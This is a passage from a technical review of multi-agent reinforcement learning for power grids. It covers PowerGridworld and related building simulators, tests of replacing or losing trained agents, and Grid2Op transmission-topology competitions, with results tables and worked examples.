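| Solar array | Share of the available power it supplies, from 0 to 100% | Low voltage anywhere on the feeder |
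| Vehicle-charging station | Charging rate for all the cars at once | Unmet demand, and total power above a threshold |

Each agent trained its own policy with PPO, without a single critic for the whole group. PPO changes a policy gradually. It divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and its training objective gives no further benefit for moving this ratio outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2.

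Biagioni and colleagues report that training converged without difficulty, which they attribute to the agents barely affecting one another's rewards. Only the solar array's reward depends on the voltage. The array's task also looks easy. More solar power raises the voltage, and the voltage never gets too high in this scenario, so full output is never worse than holding power back.

The case study was built to show that the software can combine different devices, and it does. It would have an obvious gap as a plan for running a feeder, because the building could draw heavily during a voltage dip without lowering its reward, and so could the charging station as long as it stayed below its threshold. The only agent rewarded for supporting the voltage has no power to supply after dark.

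### CityLearn and GridLearn

Biagioni and colleagues compare PowerGridworld with two related packages, which also train controllers for buildings but give users less freedom to change the scenario. The table describes all three as of 2021.

| | CityLearn | GridLearn | PowerGridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Comparing controllers on shared tasks | The same, with voltage added | Building new scenarios |
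| Power flow | None | Yes | Yes |
| Time step | 1 hour | Less than an hour | User's choice |
| Heating and cooling needs | Always met | Always met | Depend on the policy |

The first row explains why CityLearn scores are easier to compare, and the second explains why they are a poor measure of a policy's effect on a grid. *CityLearn v2* (Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues, 2024) states that the package has no grid model, so a building can draw unlimited power except during a simulated outage. A policy could therefore score well with a schedule that would overload the local line.

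The last row also matters for safety. LF Energy's *CityLearn* describes an internal backup controller that keeps occupants comfortable whatever the agents decide. This is sensible in a real building, but in a simulation it can hide bad decisions, because the final temperature looks fine whether the policy or the backup was responsible. *CityLearn v3* (Fonseca, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by recording the action a controller requested separately from the one the simulated equipment carried out. If a policy tries to charge a car that has already left, the record shows both the request and an applied power of zero. The new version also limits each building's power and lets the user choose the time step.

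GridLearn adds a power flow to CityLearn's buildings. Pigott, Crozier and colleagues (2021), in *GridLearn*, simulated 192 buildings on a 33-bus network, half of them with RL policies and half with fixed rules. Each agent's reward depended only on the voltage v at its own bus:

reward = 1 − [α (v − 1)]²

where α is a scaling factor for the building. No building has to share data with its neighbors, and there is no common penalty to split. But an agent also has no reason to consider what its actions do to the voltage elsewhere, and in some periods the policies raised one bus's voltage and pushed another's higher than the fixed rules did.

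Pigott and colleagues' main result is a 34% reduction in overvoltages, with readings above 1.04 p.u. falling from 812 to 532. That count includes voltages between 1.04 and 1.05, which the usual limits allow. Readings above 1.03 fell by only 3%, and readings below 0.96 by less than 2%. The overall improvement was small, though the result is somewhat more convincing because the policies were trained on weather from a different climate zone.

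GridLearn also shows why the difference between requested and applied actions matters. During the test, the policies commanded the batteries to discharge continuously, but the batteries ran empty near the start and delivered no power after that. Someone who looked only at the commands would have thought the batteries were supporting the grid.

### What the simulation leaves out

All agents in PowerGridworld act at the same time and at a fixed interval. Real devices, however, work at different speeds. A building's temperature changes over many minutes, while a solar panel's electronics can respond within a fraction of a second. Biagioni and colleagues planned to add several time scales. Without them, the chosen interval determines which problems the simulation can reveal. If a charger draws 60 kW for one minute and nothing for the next fourteen, a 15-minute step records only the 4 kW average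 and misses the peak that might have lowered the voltage.

PowerGridworld's central program can collect measurements from the agents and pass them on at each step, but users must write their own code for anything more elaborate, such as negotiation between neighbors. They must also write code to simulate messages that arrive late or not at all, a common problem on real equipment.

The power flow imposes a deeper limit because it gives only the voltages after the grid has settled, not how they change before then. Pigott and colleagues mention that conventional inverter controls, each of which responds to the voltage at its own connection, can set off oscillations. A power flow could show an acceptable final voltage for a combination of actions that would keep a real grid from settling. Chen and colleagues wrote their own simulator for training and testing, based on equations for how the generators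 behave over time. A user could add such a model to PowerGridworld, which accepts other solvers, but neither case study includes one.

Both case studies are also small, with three agents each, and handle voltage only through rewards. Neither tests a safety filter or a fallback controller, so they provide no evidence about how well a system with such protections would work.

### Who has used it since

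Feng and colleagues extended the building example furthest. They placed 12 agents on a 13-bus feeder, each with solar panels, a battery and air conditioning, and added a market in which the agents trade electricity. The agents split the voltage penalty equally, as in the original. The researchers chose PPO over MADDPG because MADDPG's critic receives every agent's data, which households may not agree to share in real use.

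Voltage violations started high and fell almost to zero about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues call this process trial and error and acknowledge that they have no proof it will always settle. They gave voltage violations a large weight, 10,000, but splitting the penalty among the agents can still leave each one with too little incentive to correct the voltage. A violation of 0.01 p.u. at one bus deducts 100 points in total but only 8.33 per agent. An agent loses 9 points for letting one zone of a building get 3°C too hot, so if that were its only way to correct the voltage, it would score better by leaving the violation in place.

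Agents in the simulated market submit their bids before the power flows, which would help in practice because someone could calculate the resulting voltages in advance. The paper suggests that a utility could do this. In the simulation, though, the calculation only produces a penalty for the agents to learn from.

The software has changed little. The code that Biagioni and colleagues published had 43 recorded changes by six people, and by August 2025 the last was more than two years old. Other users had made 30 copies to work on. The installation instructions specify Python 3.8, a version of the programming language that lost official support in 2024. NREL has since become the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), whose web page *Reinforcement Learning Research*, updated in December 2025, still presents PowerGridworld as a notable example of the laboratory's work.

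Newer packages are much faster. PowerGridworld runs its agents one after another, whereas Pan and colleagues moved the whole simulation onto a graphics processor. Training on their twelve-agent task took 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours when the simulation ran on an ordinary processor. This makes it practical to repeat training many times and to test policies in unusual conditions, which was not attempted in the PowerGridworld case studies. Pan and colleagues caution that a strong score on their benchmark does not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

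*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) reuses the three-building example, including the shared penalty, to measure how trained agents' performance changes when they get new partners.

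## Replacing agents in a trained PowerGridworld team

A team of policies trained together on one feeder will not stay intact for long, because batteries fail, buildings change hands, and owners switch suppliers. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, by Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, measures what happens to a trained team when outside agents replace some of its members. The group, mostly at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, presented the work at a workshop in 2023. An infrastructure simulation center run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, funded it. The researchers modeled their method on car crash tests, causing a disturbance at a known moment under controlled conditions and measuring the damage.

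### The replacement test

The test used PowerGridworld's example of buildings that share a voltage penalty, with five buildings instead of three. Each building's agent learned its own policy with PPO, using a small network with two layers of 128 units.

The researchers trained another team of five agents with the same settings but a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The two teams scored about the same. The researchers then ran the main team and, halfway through each run, replaced one, two or three of its agents with agents from the other team. In separate runs, they replaced one agent with an untrained policy.

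| Replacement at the halfway point | Effect on the team's score |
|---|---|
| One or two agents from the outside team | Slight |
| Three agents from the outside team | Dramatic fall |
| One untrained agent | Much worse than three from the outside team |

Fujimoto and colleagues plot these effects but give no numerical sizes. They conclude that the team copes well with losing a minority of its members but not a majority.

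If that pattern held on a real feeder, an operator who replaced one agent a year without retraining the others would notice little in the first two years, then see performance collapse in the third. The operator would need to track how many agents had been replaced since the team last trained together, rather than how many were replaced on one visit.

### Why a competent stranger can do harm

The outside agents were good at the task, so their skill can't explain the fall. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe a general problem with training agents together. The agents develop arbitrary conventions that work within their own group but fail with unfamiliar partners. On a feeder, a convention might be a division of labor over which buildings cut their demand when the voltage dips. Suppose the voltage stays within limits only if the five buildings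 together cut at least 50 kW, and the two teams have learned these habits:

| Building | Main team's cut | Outside team's cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kW | 10 kW |
| 2 | 10 kW | 10 kW |
| 3 | 20 kW | 0 kW |
| 4 | 10 kW | 20 kW |
| 5 | 10 kW | 20 kW |
| Total | 60 kW | 60 kW |

Both teams accomplish the task. If outside agents replace the main team's agents in buildings 1 and 2, the total stays at 60 kW. If they also replace the agent in building 3, the total drops to 40 kW and the voltage falls too low. But replacing only the agent in building 3 would have the same effect.

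The real result may also have depended on which agents were replaced. A main team with three replacements has three outside agents that trained together and two original agents that are strangers to them, so it is also the outside team with two replacements. If two strangers in a team of five generally did little harm, this mixed team should have performed well, and it didn't. So whether the replacements are a minority or a majority can't be the whole explanation. Testing all ten ways to choose three agents out of five, along with the reverse swaps into the outside team, would help separate the effect of how many agents are replaced from the effect of which ones.

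The harm from the untrained agent is easier to understand because its commands are close to random, which makes its own building uncomfortable whatever the other four agents do. If the team's score is the sum of the five rewards, part of the fall comes from that building alone rather than from worse teamwork. A corrupted file or a controller that resets to its factory state could have a similar effect, even though nobody would install an untrained policy on purpose.

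### What an average hides

Researchers often judge a policy by its average score over many episodes. A policy that scores 10 in each of 100 episodes has the same average as one that declines steadily from 15 to 5, but the declining policy is clearly the worse choice for the next 100 episodes. Fujimoto and colleagues use a similar example to argue for plotting performance over time.

Short failures can also disappear in an average. Fonseca and colleagues ran one battery controller through the same simulated week twice in CityLearn v3, once normally and once with faults in the data and equipment. During the four hours when commands to the batteries were lost, the community's net demand was about 25 kilowatts higher than in the normal run. Over the whole week, all the faults together raised the cost by only about 0.4% of a reference controller's cost, so someone who checked only the weekly bill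 would probably have missed them.

### An exact comparison run

A fall in the score after a replacement doesn't prove that the replacement caused it, because the weather or the demand may have changed at the same time. Difference-in-differences, a method that economists use widely, deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group:

effect = (changed team after − changed team before) − (untouched team after − untouched team before)

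Suppose a team's reward falls from −100 to −130 per episode after a replacement, while an untouched team stays at −100. The replacement's effect is (−130 + 100) − (−100 + 100) = −30 per episode, or −1,500 over 50 episodes. If a heat wave had lowered the untouched team's reward to −110, the replacement's effect would be only −20 per episode, and the heat wave would account for the other −10.

The method normally depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly, which is that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the intervention. A simulator removes the doubt. If it is deterministic and the random seed is fixed, the same agents take the same actions and receive the same rewards every time. The researchers can therefore run the same team twice, once with the replacement and once without. The first halves are identical, the "before" terms cancel, and the effect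 is simply the difference between the second halves. (Graphics processors can introduce small variations even with a fixed seed, so the team followed the software maker's advice for suppressing them.)

An operator can't rerun last Tuesday with a different agent in building 3. The closest equivalent would be to compare the feeder with a similar one where nothing changed, which would require the same assumption again.

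### Forecasting when the timing is unknown

The crash-test method also requires control over when the disturbance happens. For situations without that control, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend recording the scores and forecasting where they are heading. Their default is Holt's damped trend method, which predicts the score h episodes ahead as

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend

The level is a smoothed estimate of the current score, the trend is its recent change per episode, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes the trend fade. Suppose the level is −130, the trend is −2 and φ is 0.9. The sum in brackets approaches 9, so the forecast settles near −148. Without damping, the forecast would reach −330 after 100 episodes, an implausible drop to infer from a short decline.

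The researchers draw a 99% prediction interval around the forecast, which is the range that should contain a future score 99% of the time. They chose 99% because the usual 95% intervals tend to be too narrow for this method. They count one algorithm as significantly better than another only if its forecast is higher and the two intervals do not overlap. They also applied the method to PowerGridworld, with outside agents switching in and out at random, and describe the results as complementing those of the controlled test.

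The choice of test can change which algorithm looks safer. In the same study, the researchers altered the images in Atari video games to mislead trained policies. When they altered every image after the halfway point, policies trained with the A2C algorithm generally held up better than those trained with PPO. When they altered images at random, the forecasts favored PPO, though the intervals overlapped in every game but one. The researchers explain this by saying that PPO policies recover better once the images return to normal.

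A cumulative total doesn't show whether a loss was lasting or severe but brief. A loss of 1,500 points could be 50 episodes at 30 points below normal, or 10 episodes at 150 below followed by a full recovery. An operator would respond differently to each. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, report the immediate drop separately and combine later performance and recovery time into an adaptation score. They also ask researchers to specify what changed in a robustness test, because the ranking of algorithms in their experiments depended on it. The PNNL result is evidence only about replacing partners in one task, so it can't support a claim that the team is robust to faulty sensors or a rewired feeder.

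### Applying the result to a real feeder

The PNNL test covers one scenario, one algorithm and one pair of trained teams. The researchers repeated each evaluation with ten random seeds, but every run used the same two teams, so the results can't show how well agents from another pair would work together. Compatibility between agents that weren't trained together can vary a great deal. Wolski and colleagues found that scores with unfamiliar partners tended to form separate clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, and they trained eight sets of agents per version of their software to capture the clusters. A different outside team might have done serious harm with one replacement, or very little with three.

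The test also measured rewards, which can't be translated directly into blackouts or damaged equipment. With a voltage penalty of 1,000 points per unit, a loss of 30 points could mean either that the voltage was 0.03 p.u. outside its limits for one step or that a few rooms were too warm while the voltage stayed within its limits. Electricity companies would care far more about the voltage, so a test meant to inform them should report the number and size of voltage violations separately.

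A deterministic simulator makes the comparison exact but leaves out much of the variation that a real team would face. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet account for random events. The replacement happens instantly, and the test includes no fallback controller. A fallback might limit the harm on a real feeder, while delays and lost messages might increase it.

The procedure does carry over. An operator who has a simulator of the feeder can test a supplier's agent in the simulated team before installing it, which costs much less than discovering a problem on the grid. Two agents with excellent individual records can still fail this test together, so their separate scores can't replace it.

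### When agents fail instead

Losing an agent can be less harmful than replacing it. Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events*, trained five agents to manage batteries on a simulated microgrid, a small network that can run when a storm cuts it off from the main grid. They tested the system on 16 days of data, with and without failed agents. Load shedding means cutting off customers' supply to keep the grid in balance.

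| Failed agents | Average daily cost | Average load shedding per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.18 | 1.72 MW |
| One | $37.16 | 1.57 MW |
| Three | $37.95 | 1.55 MW |

With three of the five agents gone, the cost rose by only 8% and load shedding fell slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the remaining agents' ability to adapt locally. The microgrid's design probably also helped. The agents control only the batteries, while fixed formulas set the output of five generators, which together can supply nearly two thirds of the maximum load. This conventional control limits the damage by keeping the generators running whatever the agents do.

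This result qualifies the PNNL finding without contradicting it. A failed agent may stop contributing, while an unfamiliar agent keeps sending commands that can work against the team. The figures also come from a network whose lines branch outwards like a tree. When the researchers tested their method on a network with loops, where power can take several routes, the highest daily cost was about 5.7 times as high.

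A much larger study makes it harder to generalize from any single test of this kind. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments on teams that controlled grid voltage, traffic signals, drones and robot hands. Some mixed another policy into the agents' actions, either a little for every agent or more heavily for one. The one-agent version resembles a partial replacement. Teams that coped well when every agent was slightly disturbed did not reliably cope when one agent was badly disturbed.

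Li, Mao and colleagues also found that a good score in normal conditions predicts robustness to mild disturbances but becomes a poor predictor as the disturbances grow. Robustness can keep changing during training after the normal score has levelled off. Two teams with equal scores, like the pair at PNNL, may therefore differ considerably in how they handle a newcomer. The researchers recommend testing robustness during training and keeping the version that does best overall, instead of automatically keeping the last one.

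### Preparing for unfamiliar partners

Fujimoto and colleagues suggest their result might improve if agents were trained specifically to work with unfamiliar partners. One such training method, Other-Play, discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices, such as which of two equally good actions a partner will pick.

Wolski and colleagues used Other-Play to test whether agents that differ only in their random seed, like the two PNNL teams, are a fair substitute for agents programmed by different people. They used 22 versions of the software to train agents to play Yokai, a cooperative game, and kept the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85, so changing the code made no meaningful difference in score.

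That is only partly reassuring about the PNNL design, because the PNNL agents trained with ordinary PPO, without Other-Play to discourage private conventions. Rival suppliers would also differ in more than the details of their code. If one supplier's reward gives more weight to comfort and another's to voltage, their agents will pursue different goals even without arbitrary conventions.

Evidence from games suggests that training can help groups as well as pairs coordinate. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested teams of up to five in Overcooked, a game in which players share a kitchen. Agents trained with their method, N-XPlay, coordinated better with a group of agents they had not trained with than did agents that had practiced only with their own team. Overcooked has no voltage limits, so someone would have to repeat the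 experiment on a simulated feeder before relying on N-XPlay there.

Teams can also prepare for losing members. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026), drones that collect data together may fail at random during a mission. For each training method, raising the probability of failure in the tests had little effect on how often the team succeeded or how long it took. Drones are easier to replace than buildings, however, because a working drone can fly a failed one's route, while an agent can't discharge a battery in another building.

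A replacement can also cause trouble unrelated to teamwork. Most policies receive their measurements as a fixed list, in which the twelfth number might be the charge of a particular battery. If new equipment changes the order of the list, the policy will treat one device's reading as another's. In one CityLearn v3 run, Fonseca and colleagues added a building and a car charger and later removed another charger and some solar panels. The table of possible commands went from 26 entries to 30 and then to 29, which a network with a fixed number of outputs can't accommodate. Their software gives every device a permanent label so that a controller can keep track of such changes. The researchers used the run to check that the labels work, but they did not test how well a trained team performs when the equipment changes.

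## Redirecting power in the Grid2Op transmission simulator

The agents in PowerGridworld change how much power devices draw from a local network. Operators of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power across a country, can also reroute power. They do this with topology actions, which switch a line on or off or rearrange the connections inside a substation. These actions cost almost nothing, whereas paying a power station to change its output can be expensive.

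In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), to test whether RL could run a simulated grid this way. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, RTE's open-source simulator. The best agents now keep a small simulated grid running for weeks, but on a large grid with unexpected line failures they usually fail within days.

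### How an overload spreads

An operator can't send power down a chosen line. The power divides among all available paths, and more of it flows along paths with lower reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. If a power station sends 100 megawatts (MW) to a city over two paths, and path B has three times the reactance of path A, then A carries 75 MW and B carries 25 MW.

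| Stage | Path A (limit 70 MW) | Path B (limit 60 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths in service | 75 MW, loading 1.07 | 25 MW, loading 0.42 |
| Path A trips | Out of service | 100 MW, loading 1.67 |
| Path B trips | Out of service | Out of service |

The city loses its supply even though the two paths could carry 130 MW between them. Any split that put between 40 and 70 MW on path A would have been safe. Path A's share of the power is

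share of A = X_B / (X_A + X_B)

where X is the reactance of each path. Raising A's reactance by 29% would reduce its flow to 70 MW. A topology action can have this effect by making the power on path A travel through more line. The alternative is to cut the transfer to 93 MW, which means paying someone to generate less at one end and more at the other.

Both remedies stop the overload, but neither makes the grid secure. If lightning disabled path A, path B would still have to carry at least 93 MW. Real operators therefore follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component. In this example, the standard would limit the transfer to 60 MW.

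### The rules of the simulation

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules of Grid2Op. Each step lasts five minutes. The agent receives the loading of every line, the output of every generator, the demand at every connection point and the current arrangement of the substations. It can then rearrange a substation, switch a line, change generators' output or use storage, if the grid has any. By default it can change only one substation and one line per step, and it must wait before changing the same equipment again.

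A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the agent can't reconnect it for some time. The overload limit is two steps in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tasks built on Grid2Op with the help of several transmission operators. The episode ends in failure as soon as any customer or generator is cut off. Otherwise it runs to a fixed length, typically a week (2,016 steps) in the competitions and four weeks in RL2Grid.

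An agent can simulate an action's effect on the present grid before taking it, but it can't find out the future weather, demand or line failures in the episode.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) explains the scoring for the late-2020 competition. An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, and 80 for completing the scenario. The last 20 points were for also reducing operating costs, but no agent earned them, so the practical maximum was 80.

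### Why there are so many actions

Each substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, conductors that join the lines, generators and customers connected to them. When everything is connected to one busbar, power can pass from any line to any other. Dividing the equipment between the busbars splits the substation in two, so some of the power has to take another path.

A substation with N pieces of equipment has 2^N possible arrangements, so one with four lines, two generators and one customer connection has 2^7 = 128. Swapping the two busbars gives an identical circuit, so only 64 are distinct. Marchesini and colleagues count 55 usable actions after further exclusions. Some substations in the larger grids have more than 65,000 arrangements.

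The smallest standard grid, with 14 substations, has 209 topology actions, and the largest, with 118, has about 73,000. Planning three actions ahead on the small grid means choosing among more than nine million sequences. The number would be larger still if several substations could change at once. Peter and Korkali (2024), in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put the full set of actions for the small grid at 1.46 × 10^15.

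### What won the competitions

The 2019 competition used the 14-substation grid. One of its two winning agents relied on its trained policy alone. According to van der Sar and colleagues, it is the only notable solution that never tested its actions in the simulator before choosing one. The other agent introduced a warning level for line loading and acted only when at least one line reached it. All later solutions adopted some version of this rule.

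The late-2020 competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times on a 36-substation grid. The adaptability track used 118 substations and varied the share of renewable power. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The best agents left nine of the 24 robustness scenarios unfinished, almost all in winter, when demand was highest.

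The program that placed second in the adaptability track used no learning. It simulated a fixed list of 200 topology actions and scored 49.32, less than two points behind the winner. In 2021, the runner-up simulated 208 actions whenever the grid was in danger and chose the one that left the lowest maximum loading, though it used a neural network to help decide when to call a human operator. In 2022, the second- and third-placed agents used no learned policy. The winner that year combined learning with a search through possible sequences of actions, and the 2023 winner combined a trained policy with conventional optimization of generator output.

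All of the top ten agents in both tracks of the late-2020 competition simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Marot and colleagues wrote that the RL teams "did not totally trust RL only decisions". The teams also cut the list of actions to 1,000 or fewer, and most used hand-written rules to reconnect lines and restore the original arrangement when possible. The scores therefore reflect simulation and engineering judgment as well as RL.

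### Acting only near an overload

RL2Grid measures how much two of these rules contribute. The idle rule does nothing while every line is below 95% of its limit. The recovery rule uses the same threshold, but in quiet periods it also returns the substations to their original arrangement, one at a time. The table gives the average share of a four-week episode that policies trained with PPO survived.

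| Grid | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with opponent | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The rules helped other algorithms even more. On the small grid, the idle rule raised the survival of DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, from 7% to 86%. A grid rarely needs intervention, so a policy that acts at every step has thousands of chances to make things worse. The rule also concentrates training on moments when decisions matter.

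These results come from the easiest version of each task, in which the agent chooses among 50 actions that did well in earlier simulations. The idle rule makes the agent do nothing most of the time, so some of the improvement may have little to do with the trained policy. Marchesini and colleagues report no do-nothing scores for comparison.

The threshold makes the grid less secure. Suppose the transfer in the cascade example were 88 MW. Path A would carry 66 MW, a loading of 0.94, and the idle rule would leave the grid unchanged. If path A then failed, path B would carry all 88 MW, a loading of 1.47. An operator following the N-1 standard would have acted before the failure.

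Marchesini and colleagues also tried to teach safety through constraints, using a version of PPO with the kind of self-adjusting penalty that Pan and colleagues tested. Even on the 14-substation grid, these policies did poorly at keeping the grid running and had worse overloads than policies trained without the constraints. The combined task was probably too hard to learn.

### Results on the smallest grid

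Most recent studies use the 14-substation grid without an opponent. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues, 2025) gives each line its own agent and trains a manager to choose which one acts. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) trains a PPO policy, then copies its decisions into a small, readable decision tree. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tests an agent that searches ahead. The table gives the average share of an episode that the agents survived.

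| Study | Episode length | Doing nothing | PPO | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrizio and colleagues | 4 weeks | 8% | Not tested | 76% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | 3 weeks | 26% | 64% | 78% |
| Zetto and colleagues | 4 weeks | 11% | 40% | 98% |

All three best agents did far better than doing nothing. The rows are not directly comparable, because the studies used different episodes and Fabrizio and colleagues tested only ten. Zetto and colleagues averaged the highest score from each of four training runs, which inflates their result.

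Average survival also makes the agents look more reliable than a grid operator would consider them. In Dmitruka and Freivalds's tests, the do-nothing agent completed 3 of 100 episodes, PPO completed 37 and the decision tree completed 59. Even the best agent therefore had a blackout in 41 of 100 three-week periods. In one of the episodes it completed, it briefly pushed a line's loading above 1.2. It still earned a high reward because Grid2Op allows short overloads.

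### Searching ahead

The agent that Zetto and colleagues tested follows AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind developed for board games. When a line's loading passes 0.98, the agent simulates up to 250 continuations and builds a tree of possible futures. At each branch it tries the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average reward that followed the action in earlier simulations, and P(a) is a trained network's estimate of how promising the action is. N is the number of simulations from that point, n(a) is the number that tried this action, and c sets how much the agent explores. For example, if c is 1 and two actions each have a P of 0.5, the first might have averaged 0.8 over 80 tries and the second 0.7 over 20. Their values are then 0.86 and 0.94, so the agent next tries the second action, which it has explored less. When the search ends, the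 agent carries out the action that led to the longest survival in the tree.

The 98% result came from a simple reward for surviving, while a reward that combined several objectives reached only 56%. Zetto and colleagues suggest that penalties for harmless changes in line loading steered the search away from actions the grid needed to survive long term.

The trained network mattered much less. An agent that searched without its guidance still survived 90% of the episode and needed fewer training steps than the guided versions. Zetto and colleagues conclude that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and the hand-written rules than in the learned policy. On a real grid, the search would also depend on demand and weather forecasts, so forecast errors would affect its choices.

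### When exhaustive simulation does as well

*Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (Dogoulis and Cordy, 2026) compared learned agents with a strong expert rule, which simulates every available action one step ahead and takes the best one. Each episode lasted a week, or 2,017 steps. On the 14-substation grid, the rule survived all five test episodes. The paper's own agent, which trains a network to predict the highest line loading after each action and considers only the most promising actions, also survived all five. PPO on its own averaged 1,679 steps.

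On the 36-substation grid, exhaustive simulation earned the highest reward. The new agent earned 95% as much and was about 200 times faster, averaging 0.9 milliseconds per step compared with 184. That is a large advantage in a competition like the one in late 2020, which allowed 30 minutes of computing for 24 week-long scenarios, or about 37 milliseconds per step. But operators who make a decision every five minutes have plenty of time for exhaustive simulation on a grid this size. Speed would matter more on a national grid, which has many more actions to test and takes longer to simulate.

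The 118-substation grid is much harder, partly because an opponent can disconnect up to three lines at once.

| Agent | Average steps survived (of 2,017) | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13 | 1 hour |
| PPO | 113 | 9 hours |
| New agent | 435 | 1.5 days |
| Topology-only version of the 2023 winner | 718 | 2.5 days |

The adapted competition winner did best, using an action list and safety rules built for this grid. Any other grid would need a new list, which would take a lot of computation to produce. The scores understate what either approach could do, because the adapted winner ran without the generator controls it had in the competition, and the new agent took only one action at a time where the rules allowed several. Even so, no agent came close to keeping the grid running for a week on average. Five episodes are too few to rank the agents precisely, but the gap between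 results on the small grid and the large one is too wide to be due to chance.

### How agents lose the grid

*Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) examined 39,635 failures by three agents on a 118-substation grid with an opponent. Each agent ran through 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times. The agent that did nothing failed in 99% of its runs. A trained agent that acts above 95% loading failed in 70%. An extended version, which also looks for a better overall arrangement once loading reaches 85%, failed in 69%. The scenarios came from the competition's training set, so the trained agents might do worse on new ones.

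The researchers then sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid just before the end.

| Main feature of the failures | Doing nothing | Trained agent | Extended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Lower demand in part of the grid | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Higher flow on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generator output | 1% | 1% | 1% |

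The trained agent cut the number of failures with many disconnected lines from 9,225 to 1,360. Most of its failures happened after it had rearranged several substations. This doesn't prove that the rearrangements caused the blackouts, because an agent that survives longer has more time to make changes, and 1,573 failures of the agent that does nothing were also in the "changed topology" group. Finding the cause would require rerunning the same scenarios without the agent's last few actions.

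About a tenth of all the failures occurred after the opponent disconnected the line between substations 21 and 22, which it did often. This left a group of customers depending on lines that could not carry the load. Those lines tripped one after another, and the grid failed in fewer than three steps. Lehna and colleagues call this a design error in the test, because no available action could have saved the grid. A real operator could have disconnected some customers to save the rest, but Grid2Op treats disconnecting customers as a failure.

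The researchers also trained a program to predict failures. It correctly distinguished stressed moments that the grid survived from moments shortly before a failure 87% of the time. Its predictions were much less certain earlier on, with an average predicted chance of survival of 38% twenty-five minutes before a failure. Half of the test examples came from shortly before a failure, a far larger share than in normal operation, so an operator who used the program as an alarm would get many more false warnings than the 87% suggests.

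### Opponents that disconnect lines

Marot and colleagues tested agents from two 2020 competitions that differed only in whether the agents faced an opponent. The table gives the agents' scores with and without the opponent.

| Agent | Trained with opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's winner | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Second place | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
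| Third place | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Agent from the earlier competition | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Rule that only reconnects lines | Not applicable | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent that had never faced an opponent lost two thirds of its score when attacked. This is an example of distribution shift, since its policy had learned to manage ordinary congestion and was poorly prepared for sudden line failures. Training with the opponent helped some agents more than others. The third-placed agent scored highest without an opponent, so an operator choosing by performance in calm conditions would have picked it, but it lost 39% of its score when the attacks began.

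After the opponent cut a major line one December morning, Baidu's agent took 20 actions in four hours, some in coordinated sequences of three to five. Marot and colleagues call some of these sequences superhuman, because operators find combinations of more than three actions hard to analyze. The agent then failed to keep the grid running after another attack that a person could probably have handled. Marot and colleagues conclude that such a program would be better as an assistant than as an autonomous controller, so the next year's competition gave agents points for raising an alarm in time for a person to help.

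### Extreme events

Peter and Korkali tested their agent under harsher conditions on the 14-substation grid. They raised demand by 25%, disconnected one to five lines at the start, and added an opponent that could attack at every step. The agent uses one policy in ordinary conditions and another once a line's loading passes a threshold.

| Lines lost at the start | Survival score with agent | Survival score without agent |
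|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.10 | 70.20 |
| 2 | 98.97 | 37.45 |
| 3 | 99.05 | 15.28 |
| 5 | 99.11 | 0.93 |

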